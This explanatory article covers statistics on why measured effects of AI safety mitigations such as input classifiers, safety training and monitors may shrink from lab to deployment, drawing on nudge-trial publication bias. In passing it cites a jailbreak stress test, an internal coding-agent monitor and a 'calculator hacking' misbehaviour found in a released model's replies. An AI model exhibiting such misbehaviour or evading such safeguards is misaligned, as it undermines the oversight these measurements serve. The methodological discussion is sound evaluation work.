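# Why measured effects of AI safety interventions may shrink between lab and deployment

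## What a reported safety effect measures, and two ways it can shrink

A mitigation is any measure meant to reduce harmful or unwanted behaviour by an AI system. Companies that build large language models, the systems behind chatbots and coding agents, use several mitigations at once and often publish a figure for how well one works, such as the share of attacks it stops or the fall in bad replies after an update. Most of these figures come from tests that the company runs before release or apart from ordinary use. Often nobody knows how well the same mitigation works once the public has the system. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a review of the science by an international group of researchers, lists the limited evidence on safeguards in real-world use as a key challenge for policymakers. In an earlier update to that review, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2025) attribute this lack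 of evidence partly to developers replacing models so quickly that researchers struggle to test safeguards under realistic conditions.

Mitigations act at different points. Safety training changes the model itself by training it further on examples or ratings of good and bad replies. An input classifier is a separate model that reads each prompt and blocks the ones likely to lead to harm. A monitor watches what the system does and raises an alert or stops the action when something looks wrong.

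### How a test estimates an effect

The effect of a mitigation is the difference in an outcome with and without it, all else being equal. A tester estimates it by comparing a treated arm (the system with the mitigation) with a control arm (the same system without it). Both arms get a sample of prompts or users, and a human or automatic grader decides whether the bad outcome occurred in each reply. AI testers can send the same prompt to both arms, an advantage over doctors, whose patients either take a drug or don't.

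Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) describes a test of this kind. Anthropic generated 10,000 jailbreaks, which are inputs written to get round a model's safety training. It sent them to two copies of its model Claude, one guarded by input and output classifiers and one with no classifiers. The jailbreaks succeeded 86% of the time against the unguarded copy and 4.4% against the guarded one. The effect was a reduction of 81.6 percentage points (pp), or about 95% in relative terms.

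Many published figures lack one of the two arms needed to measure an effect. *Mind the Mitigation Gap* (Bowen, Dombrowski et al., 2025) reviewed the safety reports for leading models and found that most companies gave results only from before mitigation or only from after it. Google's report on Gemini 1.5 gave only the results after mitigation, and Anthropic's on Claude 3.5 gave only those from before. The effect of a monitor is even harder to measure. OpenAI ran one over tens of millions of its own staff's coding sessions, and SecurityBrief New Zealand reported about 1,000 moderate-severity alerts in five months, many of them set off by deliberate internal attacks. An alert count is useful, but it doesn't measure the monitor's effect because there is no figure for how much harm would have followed without the monitor.

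Even with two arms, the measured effect depends on which control the tester picked. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) reports on an update to its GPT-5 model for users in distress. On difficult mental-health conversations, clinicians counted 39% fewer undesired replies from the update than from GPT-4o, an older model. On another set of difficult conversations, automatic graders scored the update at 92% compliant with the company's standards, compared with 27% for the version of GPT-5 from two months earlier. Both figures describe the same update, but the controls, graders and prompts were different.

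### Standard error, significance and power

A test uses a limited number of prompts, so another batch of the same kind would give a somewhat different result. The standard error measures how far an estimate typically falls from the value that unlimited prompts of that kind would give. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) sets out the formulas for language models. For a failure rate *p* measured on *n* independent prompts, the standard error is √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*).

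Suppose the control arm fails on 40 of 100 prompts, and the treated arm on 20 of another 100. The standard errors are 4.9 pp and 4.0 pp. The standard error of the difference is the square root of the sum of their squares, about 6.3 pp. The 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors either side of the estimated 20 pp difference, from 7.6 to 32.4 pp. It excludes zero, so the result is statistically significant at the usual 5% level. If the mitigation did nothing, chance would produce a difference this large less than one time in twenty. But the interval is wide enough that the data are compatible both with a mitigation that removes about a fifth of the failures and with one that removes about four-fifths.

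Power is the probability that a study will find a significant result when the true effect has a given size. Researchers usually aim for 80%, and the smallest true effect that gives a study this much power is its minimum detectable effect. This is about 2.8 standard errors, or 18 pp for the test above. If the true effect were 10 pp, from 40% to 30%, only about a third of such tests would reach significance. In those tests, chance would have pushed the estimate to roughly 13 pp or more, so selecting for significant results would overstate the effect.

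Using the same prompts in both arms usually makes the estimated difference more precise, since a prompt that is hard for one version tends to be hard for the other. In Miller's worked example, a paired test needs about 1,000 questions to reliably detect a difference of 3 percentage points. Related prompts reduce precision, because many questions about one passage of text provide less information than the same number of unrelated questions. On one reading test, Miller found that the correct standard error was three times the one calculated by treating the questions as independent. A set of jailbreaks built from a handful of templates can have the same problem.

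Small safety tests do mislead in practice. In *Phantom Gains*, Xu, Yan and colleagues (2026) trained a model on its own answers and checked whether it had become less willing to refuse harmful requests. They found a 10-point drop in refusals with ten prompts, but no drop with fifty. Three repeats gave changes of −1.5, −11.5 and −0.5 points, and the second was statistically significant on its own. The researchers concluded only that any change was smaller than about eleven points.

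That caution can get lost when results are repeated. Anthropic's 2025 test also found that the classifiers raised refusals of harmless requests by 0.38 percentage points in a sample of 5,000 real conversations, an increase that was not statistically significant. When Anthropic later introduced a successor system, it repeated the 0.38 figure without that qualification. It also announced an 87% drop in refusals, which matches a fall from 0.38% to the new system's 0.05%. The improvement may well be real, but its size depends on a starting figure that was not statistically distinguishable from zero in the first test.

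### Inflation and context shift

Say a company reports an effect from a test and the effect in use turns out smaller. The gap splits into two parts:

reported effect − deployment effect = (reported effect − true effect in the test) + (true effect in the test − true effect in use)

The true effect in the test is what the company would find if it could repeat the test without limit, on fresh prompts of the same kind, with correct grading and every result counted. It cancels out on the right-hand side, so the equation always holds. The first bracket is inflation, the amount by which the report overstates the true effect in the test. The second is context shift, the change in the true effect between test and use due to differences in the users, the inputs, the model or the software around it.

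Epidemiologists make the same split. Westreich, Edwards and colleagues (2018), in *Target Validity and the Hierarchy of Study Designs*, define a trial's total error for a given population as internal bias plus external bias. If a drug works differently in men and women, the results of a trial with 75% women apply better to a population with the same mix than to one with 25% women. The paper therefore calls it a category error to say that a trial has "good external validity" without naming the population. Likewise, a test of a classifier might be a good guide to its performance on a public chatbot but a poor guide to its performance on a chemical company's internal assistant.

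Chance can push an estimate up or down, and over many tests these errors roughly cancel. Estimates become systematically inflated when someone selects the test set with the best result, the more favorable grader, or only the studies that came out well. The average effect of nudges (small changes in how a choice is presented) was 8.7 percentage points in academic journals but 1.4 percentage points in the complete records of two government units, and selective publication explains most of the gap.

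Larger samples, an analysis fixed in advance, publication of every result and independent repeats all reduce inflation, but they don't address context shift. If the test prompts are unlike those in actual use, a larger sample only gives a more precise estimate of the effect on test prompts, and an outside team that repeats the same test will get a similar result. To address context shift, the tester has to change the conditions by drawing prompts from actual use, measuring the effect separately for the kinds of user and language that matter, or running the comparison in the live product. The result of a live test can still be inflated if the company runs five tests and publishes only the most favorable.

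It can be hard to decide which of the two parts a flaw belongs to. *Bias modelling in evidence synthesis*, a methods paper on combining studies of uneven quality, suggests writing a short protocol for an idealised version of the study, with the population, comparison and outcome its researchers intended and no internal flaws. Differences between the real study and the idealised one are internal, and differences between the idealised study and the question at hand are external. A grader that misses half the harmful replies it is supposed to catch therefore belongs under inflation, even if it makes the effect look smaller (inflation can be negative). A test that contained only English prompts belongs under context shift.

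### Absolute and relative effects

An effect can also shrink when nothing has gone wrong. Suppose a mitigation halves failures everywhere. A company tests it on hard prompts, chosen because they tend to make the model fail, and by luck or selection reports a reduction of more than half.

| | Failures without | Failures with | Absolute effect | Relative effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reported from the hard test | 40% | 14% | 26 pp | 65% |
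| True in the hard test | 40% | 20% | 20 pp | 50% |
| True in ordinary traffic | 0.02% | 0.01% | 0.01 pp | 50% |

The reported effect is 25.99 percentage points larger than the effect in deployment, with 6 points due to inflation and 19.99 due to context shift. In relative terms, the reported effect is still inflated (65% against 50%), but the context shift is zero because the mitigation removes the same share of failures in deployment as in the test. The context shift appears in percentage points because failures are much rarer in deployment.

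Westreich and colleagues point out that when the starting rate changes, the absolute effect, the relative effect or both must change too, unless the mitigation does nothing. This is because the absolute effect equals the starting rate times the relative effect. The relative effect is the better guide to whether a mitigation keeps working in new conditions. The absolute effect measures how much harm is avoided, and even a small one can matter. For example, a reduction of 0.01 percentage points across a billion replies means 100,000 fewer harmful replies.

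Testers still have a good reason to use hard prompts, because they need far fewer of them to detect an effect. Detecting the fall from 40% to 20% with 80% power takes about 80 prompts in each arm, while detecting the fall from 0.02% to 0.01% takes about 235,000. Medical researchers enrol high-risk patients for the same reason. Real rates can be close to the invented 0.02%. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) found a kind of misbehaviour they call calculator hacking in about 35 of every 100,000 replies from a released OpenAI model. They describe the usual test prompts as a deliberately distorted sample of what users send.

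The October 2025 update illustrates the two scales. On hard conversations about psychosis, mania and similar symptoms, the share of replies falling short dropped from 73% to 8%, a relative cut of 89%. For self-harm it dropped from 23% to 9% (61%), and for emotional dependence on the chatbot from 50% to 3% (94%). For the same topics in live traffic, OpenAI estimated cuts of 65%, 65% and about 80%. The relative effect was therefore smaller in use for two of the topics and about the same for self-harm. The estimates don't show whether inflation or context shift explains the difference, and OpenAI had added other safeguards for self-harm over the same period. The absolute effect in traffic must be tiny. About 0.01% of messages showed possible signs of psychosis or mania, so even if every reply to them had been bad before, a 65% cut would be less than 0.01 percentage points of all messages.

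When a report gives a percentage improvement without a starting rate, readers may not be able to tell whether the increase is relative or in percentage points. OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) reports that safe responses in long conversations about suicide and self-harm "improved by 50%". If 40% of responses were safe before, the new rate could be 60% (a relative increase of 50%) or 90% (an increase of 50 percentage points). Unsafe responses would fall by a third in the first case and by five-sixths in the second.

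So far we have assumed that a mitigation halves failures everywhere, but real mitigations are less uniform. A filter that catches clumsy attempts but misses expert ones would work better among ordinary users than against a panel of professional attackers, so its relative effect would grow on release. An effect can also change sign. *Alignment Backfire (2026)* tested safety instructions on groups of interacting models in 16 languages and found that the instructions backfired in some of them. The paper lists eight affected languages, including Chinese, Arabic, French and Japanese. A company that had tested only in English would have reported a benefit, perhaps accurately, while making its product less safe for speakers of those languages.

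## Comparing published nudge studies with complete government records

Researchers need a record of every trial, including those that found no effect, to work out how much published results overstate the true effects. Two government units in the United States kept such a record for nudges, which change how a choice is presented without forbidding any option or significantly changing financial incentives. In one trial, a unit rewrote an email that asked members of the armed forces to re-enrol in a savings plan. The new version was simpler and more personal, set out clear steps, and stressed what the reader stood to lose. The control group got the usual email.

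DellaVigna and Linos (2022), in *RCTs to Scale*, compared the units' records with nudge trials published in academic journals. An RCT, or randomised controlled trial, randomly assigns people to a treatment or control group.

### Two samples chosen by the same rules

The Office of Evaluation Sciences works with federal agencies, and the North American office of the Behavioural Insights Team worked mainly with cities. Both began in 2015 and logged each trial's plan and results in an internal registry, whatever the outcome. By July 2019 they had run 165 trials of 347 nudges on almost 37 million people.

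DellaVigna and Linos kept the trials that they could compare on a single scale. They dropped 13 that weren't randomised, 15 without a clear control group, 3 that used financial incentives, and 8 whose main outcome wasn't a yes-or-no matter such as getting vaccinated. That left 126 trials. They also dropped two nudges that changed a default, which is what happens if a person does nothing. The final sample has 241 nudges and about 23.5 million people. (An earlier version, DellaVigna and Linos's 2020 working paper, gives 243 nudges and slightly different averages.)

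For the journal sample, the researchers started with 102 papers from two meta-analyses, which pool the results of earlier studies. Removing laboratory experiments, surveys about hypothetical choices and non-randomised studies left 52 papers. Applying the rules on incentives, yes-or-no outcomes and defaults left 26, with 74 nudges and 505,337 people. The researchers added no papers by hand, even influential ones, to keep their own judgment out of the selection.

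| | Academic journals | Government units |
|---|---|---|
| Trials | 26 | 126 |
| Nudges | 74 | 241 |
| Average take-up in the control arm | 26.0% | 17.3% |
| Average effect | 8.7 pp | 1.4 pp |
| Average effect relative to control | 33.4% | 8.0% |
| Median effect | 4.1 pp | 0.5 pp |
| Median number of people in a treated arm | 484 | 10,006 |
| Median minimum detectable effect | 6.3 pp | 0.8 pp |

The average effect on take-up, the share of people who did what the nudge encouraged, was six times as large in the journals as in the government records. The relative effect was also about four times as large, so different starting rates don't explain the gap. The gap is smaller in log odds, a scale on which a rise from 1% to 2% counts for much more than a rise from 50% to 51%. On that scale, the article's supplement reports an average of 0.50 for the journals, slightly less than twice the 0.27 for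 the government records.

Thirteen of the 241 nudges in the government records had a statistically significant effect in the wrong direction, compared with none of the 74 published in journals.

### Signs of missing results

If journals published every trial, the number of results should not jump at the threshold for statistical significance. DellaVigna and Linos checked this using the t-statistic, which is the effect divided by its standard error and is above 1.96 for a significant result. Most papers test more than one nudge, so they took the highest t-statistic from each paper. Nine papers fell between 1.96 and 2.96, but only two fell between 0.96 and 1.96. Within half a point of the threshold, six papers were above it and one was below.

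The numbers are small, but chance is an unlikely explanation. If a paper were equally likely to fall on either side, nine or more of the eleven would land above the line only about 3% of the time. The government trials show no such jump. The journals show none either when all 74 nudges are counted separately, which suggests that a paper needs one significant result to get published and can then include non-significant ones. Only three of the 26 papers had no significant nudge, and two of those emphasised a significant result in a subgroup or on a different outcome.

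Another sign is that the journal trials least able to detect small effects had the largest reported effects. For each extra percentage point in a trial's minimum detectable effect, the reported effect was about 1.05 points higher. In the government trials, the increase was 0.21 points, which was not statistically distinguishable from zero.

DellaVigna and Linos then estimated how many results were missing, using a statistical model adapted from the economists Isaiah Andrews and Maximilian Kasy. They found that a study with no significant result was about one-tenth as likely to appear in a journal as a study with at least one. This ratio of 0.10 is imprecise, with a standard error of 0.13. It reflects both studies that journals reject and studies that researchers never write up.

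Correcting for the missing studies lowers the average journal effect from 8.7 to 3.9 percentage points (standard error 1.9), which removes 66% of the 7.3-point gap between the two samples. A fuller model that also accounts for the kinds of nudge in each sample attributes 77% of the gap to selective publication and about 20% to the kinds of nudge. The article's abstract gives the share due to selective publication as "about 70 percent", but the true share could be well above or below that, because the 66% and 77% estimates have standard errors of 26 and 19 percentage points.

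### Why the estimate fell from the whole gap to about 70%

In 2020, DellaVigna and Linos wrote that selective publication could account for the full difference between the published studies and the government records. They based this mainly on the relationship between a trial's precision and its reported effect. They used it to predict the effect in a hypothetical trial large enough to eliminate chance error, and got about 1 percentage point for both samples.

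The 2022 article repeats this calculation and gets the same result, but notes that researchers may choose small samples because they expect a large effect, and that they may sometimes be right. If so, part of the link between small trials and large effects is real, and the calculation overstates the effect of selection.

The model of missing studies never explained the whole gap. In the working paper, the corrected journal effect was 3.16 pp, still more than double the government average. The 2022 estimate is higher, at 3.89 pp, and DellaVigna and Linos now base their headline share on the model. The evidence that results are missing hardly changed between the two versions. Both have the same cluster above the significance line and the same estimated publication probability of 0.10.

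### Different nudges and different conditions

One objection to this comparison is that the two samples tested different kinds of nudges. Researchers delivered 28% of the journal nudges in person, and those nudges had an average effect of 14.8 percentage points. Only two of the 241 government nudges involved personal contact, and most of the rest went out by email, letter or postcard. The journal sample also had more nudges about the environment, which had unusually large effects.

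Adjusting for such characteristics without correcting for selection shrinks the gap from 7.3 to 2.4 percentage points. But this overstates their importance, because in-person trials tend to be small, and selection inflates the measured effects of small trials the most. The two explanations overlap, so their separate shares can't be added together. Estimating them jointly, as the fuller model does, reduces the share explained by the kinds of nudge to about a fifth of the gap.

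Academic involvement doesn't seem to affect effect size much. University faculty led or worked on half of the trials at the Office of Evaluation Sciences, and those trials had an average effect of 1.0 pp, the same as the average across all the office's trials. The Behavioural Insights Team ran its trials without faculty and averaged 1.7 pp.

Government staff had less freedom in designing their trials. DellaVigna and Linos asked the people who worked on each set of trials how close the final nudge was to the one they had wanted, from 1 (vastly different) to 5 (exactly the same). The average was 4.0 for the journal trials and 3.0 for the government ones. Differences in this rating, staff time and project length explained only a modest part of the gap in measured effects. However, constraints can also limit which nudges an agency tries at all. For example, a city can email 100,000 residents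 much more easily than send someone to talk to each of them.

Leaving out defaults could also have made government nudges look weaker than they are. The two default interventions that DellaVigna and Linos excluded raised take-up by 9.4 and 11.2 pp among 1.3 million people. Adding them back only raises the government average from 1.39 to 1.46 pp, because there are so few. The journal average also rises, from 8.7 to 9.6 pp, so the exclusion doesn't explain the gap. But it makes 1.4 pp a poor guide to what an agency could achieve by changing defaults often. DellaVigna and Linos regard that figure as a likely lower bound on what behavioural science can do, partly because an agency that tests several nudges can adopt the best one.

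This comparison doesn't isolate the effect of context shift. The government units didn't repeat the journal trials with the same nudges, so the data can't show how much less effective a particular nudge becomes when an agency takes it over from a researcher.

### Lucky results and good ideas

Suppose researchers try ten nudges and only two work well. If journals publish only those two, the published average will be far above the average for all ten, even if both published effects are accurate. Selective publication can favor effective nudges as well as lucky results, and DellaVigna and Linos acknowledge that they can't measure how much it favors each.

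Their simulations offer a clue. They took the distribution of true effects that the model estimates for journal nudges and varied the sample sizes and the degree of selection:

| Simulated journal nudges | All trials published | Selective publication |
|---|---|---|
| Small samples, as in the journals | 3.8 pp | 7.3 pp |
| Large samples, as in the government units | 3.8 pp | 6.3 pp |

Selective publication raises the average published effect a great deal even when samples are large, whereas small samples alone leave it unchanged. Chance errors in trials that large are usually well under 1 percentage point, so most of the rise from 3.8 to 6.3 percentage points must come from leaving out nudges that had very little effect.

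The 70% figure describes the gap between two averages, and doesn't mean that a typical published effect is 70% too large. An agency copying one published nudge needs to know whether that result was inflated by chance, but an agency designing a new nudge needs the average over everything people have tried, so the missing failures matter even if every published number is correct.

The government records also allow a rough check on the correction. Researchers had written up 16 of the 126 government trials as academic papers, and significant results seem to be over-represented among them. Yet their average effect was 0.97 pp, somewhat lower than the 1.39 pp for all 126 trials. When DellaVigna and Linos applied their correction to these 16 trials, the estimate fell to 0.36 pp, which is even further from the full-record average. Sixteen trials are too few to discredit the method, and their topics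 may have differed from those of the other trials, but this result is a reason to treat the corrected journal effect of 3.9 pp as a rough estimate.

### What experts expected

DellaVigna and Linos also asked 237 people, recruited through email lists and Twitter, to predict the average effect in each sample. Each person read how the study worked and saw three examples of nudges.

| Median forecast | Academic journals | Government units |
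|---|---|---|
| All 237 respondents | 6.0 pp | 4.0 pp |
| Academic researchers (66) | 7.0 pp | 4.0 pp |
| Nudge unit practitioners (28) | 3.3 pp | 1.95 pp |
| Actual result | 8.7 pp | 1.4 pp |

Most respondents expected smaller effects in the government trials than in the journal studies, but their forecasts for the government trials were still much too high. The practitioners' forecasts were close for the government trials and far too low for the journal studies. DellaVigna and Linos suggest that each group generalised from the results it usually sees. As far as the two researchers know, the practitioners had no systematic estimate of their own, so experience with ordinary, unselected trials may have been enough to make their expectations realistic. People who had run more field experiments also made better forecasts. The median forecast for the government trials was 5.0 pp among people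 who had never run one and 3.5 pp among those who had run at least five.

Inflated expectations can lead to more inflated results. A researcher who expects an effect of 7 pp may settle for a sample that can reliably detect only effects of 6 pp or more. If the true effect is 2 pp, any statistically significant result will exaggerate it. DellaVigna and Linos treat this as only a plausible explanation for the small journal samples, because they didn't observe how those researchers planned their trials.

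The respondents were worse at predicting which nudges would work best. Across 14 examples, the link between the median forecast and the actual effect was weak and not statistically significant. Experienced forecasters did no better than inexperienced ones.

### The dispute over the average nudge

A much larger meta-analysis, published in the same month as the article, seemed to support nudging. In *The effectiveness of nudging*, Mertens, Herberz and colleagues (2022) pooled 447 effects from 212 publications and found an average Cohen's *d* of 0.43. Cohen's *d* is the difference between the two arms divided by the standard deviation, a measure of how much individuals vary, which allows studies with different outcomes to be combined. They reported moderate publication bias but emphasised the uncorrected average.

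Maier, Bartoš and colleagues (2022), in *No evidence for nudging after adjusting for publication bias*, reanalysed the same data. They combined several ways of correcting for selection, giving more weight to those that fitted the data better, and the average effect fell from 0.43 to 0.04. In the main analysis, the data were about equally compatible with an average effect of zero and a nonzero one, so "no evidence" in the title does not mean the paper showed that nudges don't work. When Maier and colleagues kept only the most precise result from each study, the average was 0.11, with weak evidence that it was above zero. They found stronger evidence against an average effect for nudges that only provide information. Effects also varied widely, so some nudges might work even if the average is close to zero.

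In *No reason to expect large and consistent effects of nudge interventions*, Szaszi, Higney and colleagues (2022) tried three other corrections and got averages of −0.01, 0.07 and 0.08. They thought the variation mattered more than the average, and argued that researchers should find out when and where nudges work. They made an exception for defaults, where they thought large effects were more predictable.

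Other critics rejected both the corrected and uncorrected averages. In *Meaningless Means #1*, Simmons, Nelson and Simonsohn (2022) looked up some of the most extreme results in the meta-analysis. The largest effect on food choices came from a cafeteria where customers ate more pasta when they were served bigger portions. The researcher who ran that study told them it had nothing to do with nudging. The largest effect of a reminder came from a trial of bedtime text messages for 46 teenagers. The messages had no significant effect overall, but the meta-analysis included only the significant result for the 20 white participants. The meta-analysts introduced this selection, since the original paper had reported the overall finding.

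In September 2026, Replication Index's *What is the Effect of Nudging?* (2026) challenged the near-zero averages. The corrections that produced those averages assume that true effects follow a symmetrical bell curve. Most published effects are small and positive, with a long tail of large ones. A bell curve centred near zero can fit this pattern only if many negative results went unpublished. Alternatively, nudges may seldom backfire, in which case few results are missing. The published data can't show which explanation is right. A method without the bell-curve assumption gave an average of 0.37 for positive results, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.14 to 0.60. That average covers only nudges that appeared to work, so an agency can't use it to predict the effect of its next nudge.

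DellaVigna and Linos had run into the same problem. When they assumed that effects followed a single bell curve, their corrected average for the journal studies was 5.2 pp. It fell to 3.9 pp when they combined two curves, one for the many small effects and one for the few large ones. They preferred the combination because it fitted the data much better. The assumed shape can therefore change a corrected average substantially.

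The government records don't need this kind of correction, because no results are missing. Their average effect is 1.4 pp, with a 95% confidence interval from about 0.8 to 2.0 pp. This is strong evidence that the kinds of nudges these units tried have some effect on average. An effect of this size is also well worthwhile, since rewording a letter that an agency already sends costs almost nothing.

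Later reviews have not settled the question for published studies. *A meta-analytic cognitive framework of nudge and sludge* (2023) pooled 144 effects of nudges that make an action easier and found an average effect of 0.29, though effects varied enormously between studies. After adjusting for publication bias, Hardaker, Asanov and colleagues (2026) reached the conclusion stated in their title, *No evidence that nonincentivized behavioral interventions effectively mitigate climate change*. *The Effectiveness of Nudging and Its Ethical Implications* (2025) recommends relying on experiments free of publication bias, and warns that wrong assumptions about how large the bias is will produce wrong corrections.

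### From nudges to AI mitigations

There is no known record of comparable size for AI mitigations, so nobody can calculate what share of their reported effects is due to selection. The sixfold gap and the 70% share come from one set of nudges and shouldn't be used to scale down AI safety figures.

Selection works in much the same way for a team that tries several versions of a safety prompt and reports the best one as it does for a researcher whose paper needs one significant nudge out of three. If the tests are small, some of the best version's lead will often be due to luck. Even with large tests, where the best version may really be good, its result is a misleading guide to how well such prompts usually work. Either way, readers need to know how many versions the team tried.

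Small samples should be easier to fix in AI research than in nudge research, because running thousands more prompts often takes only an afternoon and doesn't require recruiting thousands more people. Some reported effects are also too large for luck to explain, such as the drop of more than 80 percentage points in Anthropic's 2025 test of its classifiers. Selection could still affect results through the choice of attacks, graders or settings, and checking for results clustered just above the threshold for statistical significance wouldn't detect it.

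In another respect, the nudge comparison may understate how much the measured effects of AI safety interventions will shrink. Both of its samples came from field trials, in which people made real choices about their taxes, vaccinations or savings. Few AI safety figures come from the field, so the change in setting could reduce the effects further, beyond correcting for any inflation in the original figures. Attackers also look for ways around a filter once it is in place, whereas people who get a reminder about a sewer bill have little reason to study how the letter works. Finally, a company may deploy a cheaper or faster version of the mitigation it tested, just as agencies sent emails where researchers had used personal contact.

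AI companies could easily copy the two units' record-keeping. The units logged every trial with its plan and sample-size calculations, kept every result, and gave outside researchers access to all of these records. A company that did the same for its mitigation tests could compare its published effects with the average effect across all its tests.

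## Estimating how much selection has inflated an effect

The average effect is simple to calculate from a complete record of trials, but most readers have only the published results and need to estimate how much selection has inflated them. The amount of inflation depends mainly on how precise the tests were and how strict the selection was.

### How a significance filter exaggerates small effects

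Suppose researchers repeat a nudge trial many times, each time with new people. The true effect is 1.5 percentage points (pp), and each trial has a standard error of 2.25 pp. The estimates vary, but their average is close to 1.5 pp. An estimate is statistically significant only if it lies at least 1.96 standard errors from zero, which here means 4.4 pp. A favourable estimate is therefore significant only if chance has raised it at least 2.9 pp above the true effect. If journals publish only these favourable, significant estimates, even the smallest published effect is nearly three times the true one.

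When estimates follow a normal distribution (the bell curve), the average of those that pass is:

average passing estimate = β + *s* × φ(*c* − β/*s*) / (1 − Φ(*c* − β/*s*))

Here β is the true effect, *s* is the standard error, and *c* is the number of standard errors an estimate must exceed, usually 1.96. φ(*x*) is the height of the standard bell curve at *x*, and Φ(*x*) is the share of its area to the left of *x*. The denominator is therefore the share of trials that pass.

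For this nudge, β/*s* is 0.67, so an estimate must be at least 1.29 standard errors above the true effect to pass. The height of the curve there is 0.173, and 9.8% of trials pass. Dividing the height by the share that pass shows that passing estimates are on average 1.76 standard errors, or 3.97 pp, too high. The published average would be about 5.5 pp.

Dividing the median minimum detectable effect by 2.8 gives a typical standard error of 2.25 pp for the journal trials that DellaVigna and Linos collected and 0.29 pp for the government trials. With a standard error of 0.29 pp, the nudge would pass almost every time, and selection would exaggerate its effect by less than 0.001 pp.

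Selection inflates the published average even when it is only partial. If journals published every significant favourable result and one in ten of the rest, the published average for the small trials would still be 3.4 percentage points.

The same formula works for an AI mitigation. Suppose a mitigation cuts harmful replies from 20% to 17%, and is tested on 200 prompts in each arm. The standard error of the difference is √(0.20 × 0.80/200 + 0.17 × 0.83/200), or 3.9 pp. Only 12% of such tests would find a significant improvement, and the average reduction measured in those tests would be 9.5 pp. Readers who saw only the significant results would think the mitigation removes almost half of harmful replies, when it removes 15%.

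| Test | True effect | Standard error | Smallest significant effect | Tests that pass | Average of those |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nudge, typical journal trial | 1.5 pp | 2.25 pp | 4.4 pp | 10% | 5.5 pp |
| Nudge, typical government trial | 1.5 pp | 0.29 pp | 0.6 pp | 99.9% | 1.5 pp |
| Mitigation, 200 prompts per arm | 3 pp | 3.9 pp | 7.6 pp | 12% | 9.5 pp |
| Mitigation, 2,000 per arm | 3 pp | 1.2 pp | 2.4 pp | 69% | 3.6 pp |
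| Mitigation, 5,000 per arm | 3 pp | 0.8 pp | 1.5 pp | 97% | 3.1 pp |

Statisticians call this exaggeration the winner's curse. *The Significance Filter, the Winner's Curse and the Need to Shrink* (van Zwet and Cator, 2020) proves that the exaggeration, as a multiple of the true effect, always falls as power rises. It also proves that when power is below 50%, the 95% confidence interval around a significant result contains the true effect less than 95% of the time. For the favourable results in the small nudge trials, the interval would contain the true effect about 74% of the time.

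An inflated result can also make the next test too small. Van Zwet and Cator point out that researchers often use a significant pilot study to decide how large the main trial should be. A team that believed the 9.5 pp figure would plan for about 220 prompts per arm but would need about 2,600 to detect the true effect with 80% power.

*With Little Power Comes Great Responsibility* (2020) shows the same pattern when researchers compare language classifiers on accuracy. Statistically significant differences become more exaggerated, and more likely to have the wrong sign, as the test set gets smaller, the true difference shrinks, or the two models agree on fewer items.

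### Picking the best of several versions

Selection can inflate an effect even when no one runs a significance test. Suppose a team builds ten versions of an input filter and tests each on its own 200 prompts. Every version lowers the true failure rate from 20% to 17%. The standard error of each measured failure rate is 2.7 percentage points, and the luckiest of ten results is on average 1.54 standard errors better than the true rate. The version with the best result will therefore seem to fail about 13% of the time, and its effect will look like 7 percentage points instead of 3.

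The advantage from luck grows slowly with the number of versions. It is 0.56 standard errors for the better of two, 1.87 for the best of twenty and 2.51 for the best of a hundred. Testing every version on the same prompts reduces this advantage, because a batch of easy prompts then helps them all. If the errors of any two versions correlate at 0.5, the best of ten looks 1.09 standard errors too good.

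Researchers can correct for this inflation by testing the winner again on fresh prompts and reporting only the second result. If the versions do differ, the winner will probably keep part of its lead. In 2026 Anthropic had AI agents search for methods of reducing ten kinds of misbehaviour, a process that can produce many candidates. It then tried the best method on a separate multi-turn audit and on a model 4.5 times as large, and the method still worked, so luck probably doesn't explain the whole gain. But the new tests also changed the conditions, so a smaller effect in them could come from either inflation or context shift.

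### Funnel plots and Egger's test

Other tools try to correct a whole literature using only published results. A funnel plot charts each study's effect against its standard error. Precise studies cluster near the average and imprecise ones spread out on both sides, forming a funnel. If small studies with poor results are missing, one corner of the funnel is empty. Egger's test fits a straight line to check whether studies with larger standard errors report larger effects.

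Both tools assume that, before selection, a study's true effect is unrelated to its precision. *Identification of and correction for publication bias* (Andrews and Kasy, 2017) shows that the test is valid under this assumption, although it cannot detect some kinds of selection.

Many analysts also use the fitted line as a correction, much as DellaVigna and Linos did for nudges. Andrews and Kasy warn against this because selection produces a curved relationship, which a straight line can badly misrepresent. In the nudge example, the average published effect is 3.7 pp for trials with a standard error of 1.5 pp, and 5.5 pp for trials with a standard error of 2.25 pp. A straight line through these two points gives an estimate of 0.3 pp at a standard error of zero, which is a fifth of the true effect.

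The assumption about precision could easily fail in AI safety. A lab that hires expert attackers will collect fewer attempts than one that generates attacks automatically, and a filter may really be better or worse at stopping experts. The standard error of a failure rate also depends on the rate itself, so a funnel plot can look lopsided even if every study used the same number of prompts and nobody hid any results.

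Refinements of the method have had mixed results. In simulations reported in *External anchors reveal target-population effects hidden by published clinical-trial evidence* (2026), a straight-line correction was nearly unbiased, and its 90% intervals contained the true effect 88% of the time. For a version that uses the squared standard error, that figure was only 48% in one of the three scenarios. Trim-and-fill, an older method that adds hypothetical studies to the side of the funnel plot where studies appear to be missing, gave results close to those with no correction.

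### Modelling the filter

Andrews and Kasy's own method, which DellaVigna and Linos adapted for nudges, estimates the filter directly. It assumes that each study has its own true effect, that its estimate is normally distributed around that effect, and that its chance of publication depends on how many standard errors the estimate is from zero. Without selection, the results of imprecise studies should look like those of precise studies with extra noise added. The method attributes departures from this pattern, such as too few results just short of significance, to the filter. It gives only relative probabilities of publication, so it can show that significant results are ten times as likely to be published as others, but not how many studies were done in total.

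A second version of the method uses replications. Suppose a team repeats a set of published experiments with the same methods and sample sizes. Without selection, pairs in which the original found 3 and the replication found 1 should be as common as the reverse. If they are five times as common, results of 3 were five times as likely to be published as results of 1. Andrews and Kasy applied this method to large replication projects in experimental economics and psychology. They estimated that significant results were more than 30 times as likely to be published as nonsignificant ones, and got similar answers from the original studies alone.

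Selection isn't always this strong, and it may not always favour significant results. In research on minimum wages, studies that found a significant loss of jobs were about three times as likely to appear as studies that found no significant effect. In a meta-analysis of deworming and children's weight, non-significant results seemed more likely to be included, but the estimate was imprecise enough to be consistent with no selection.

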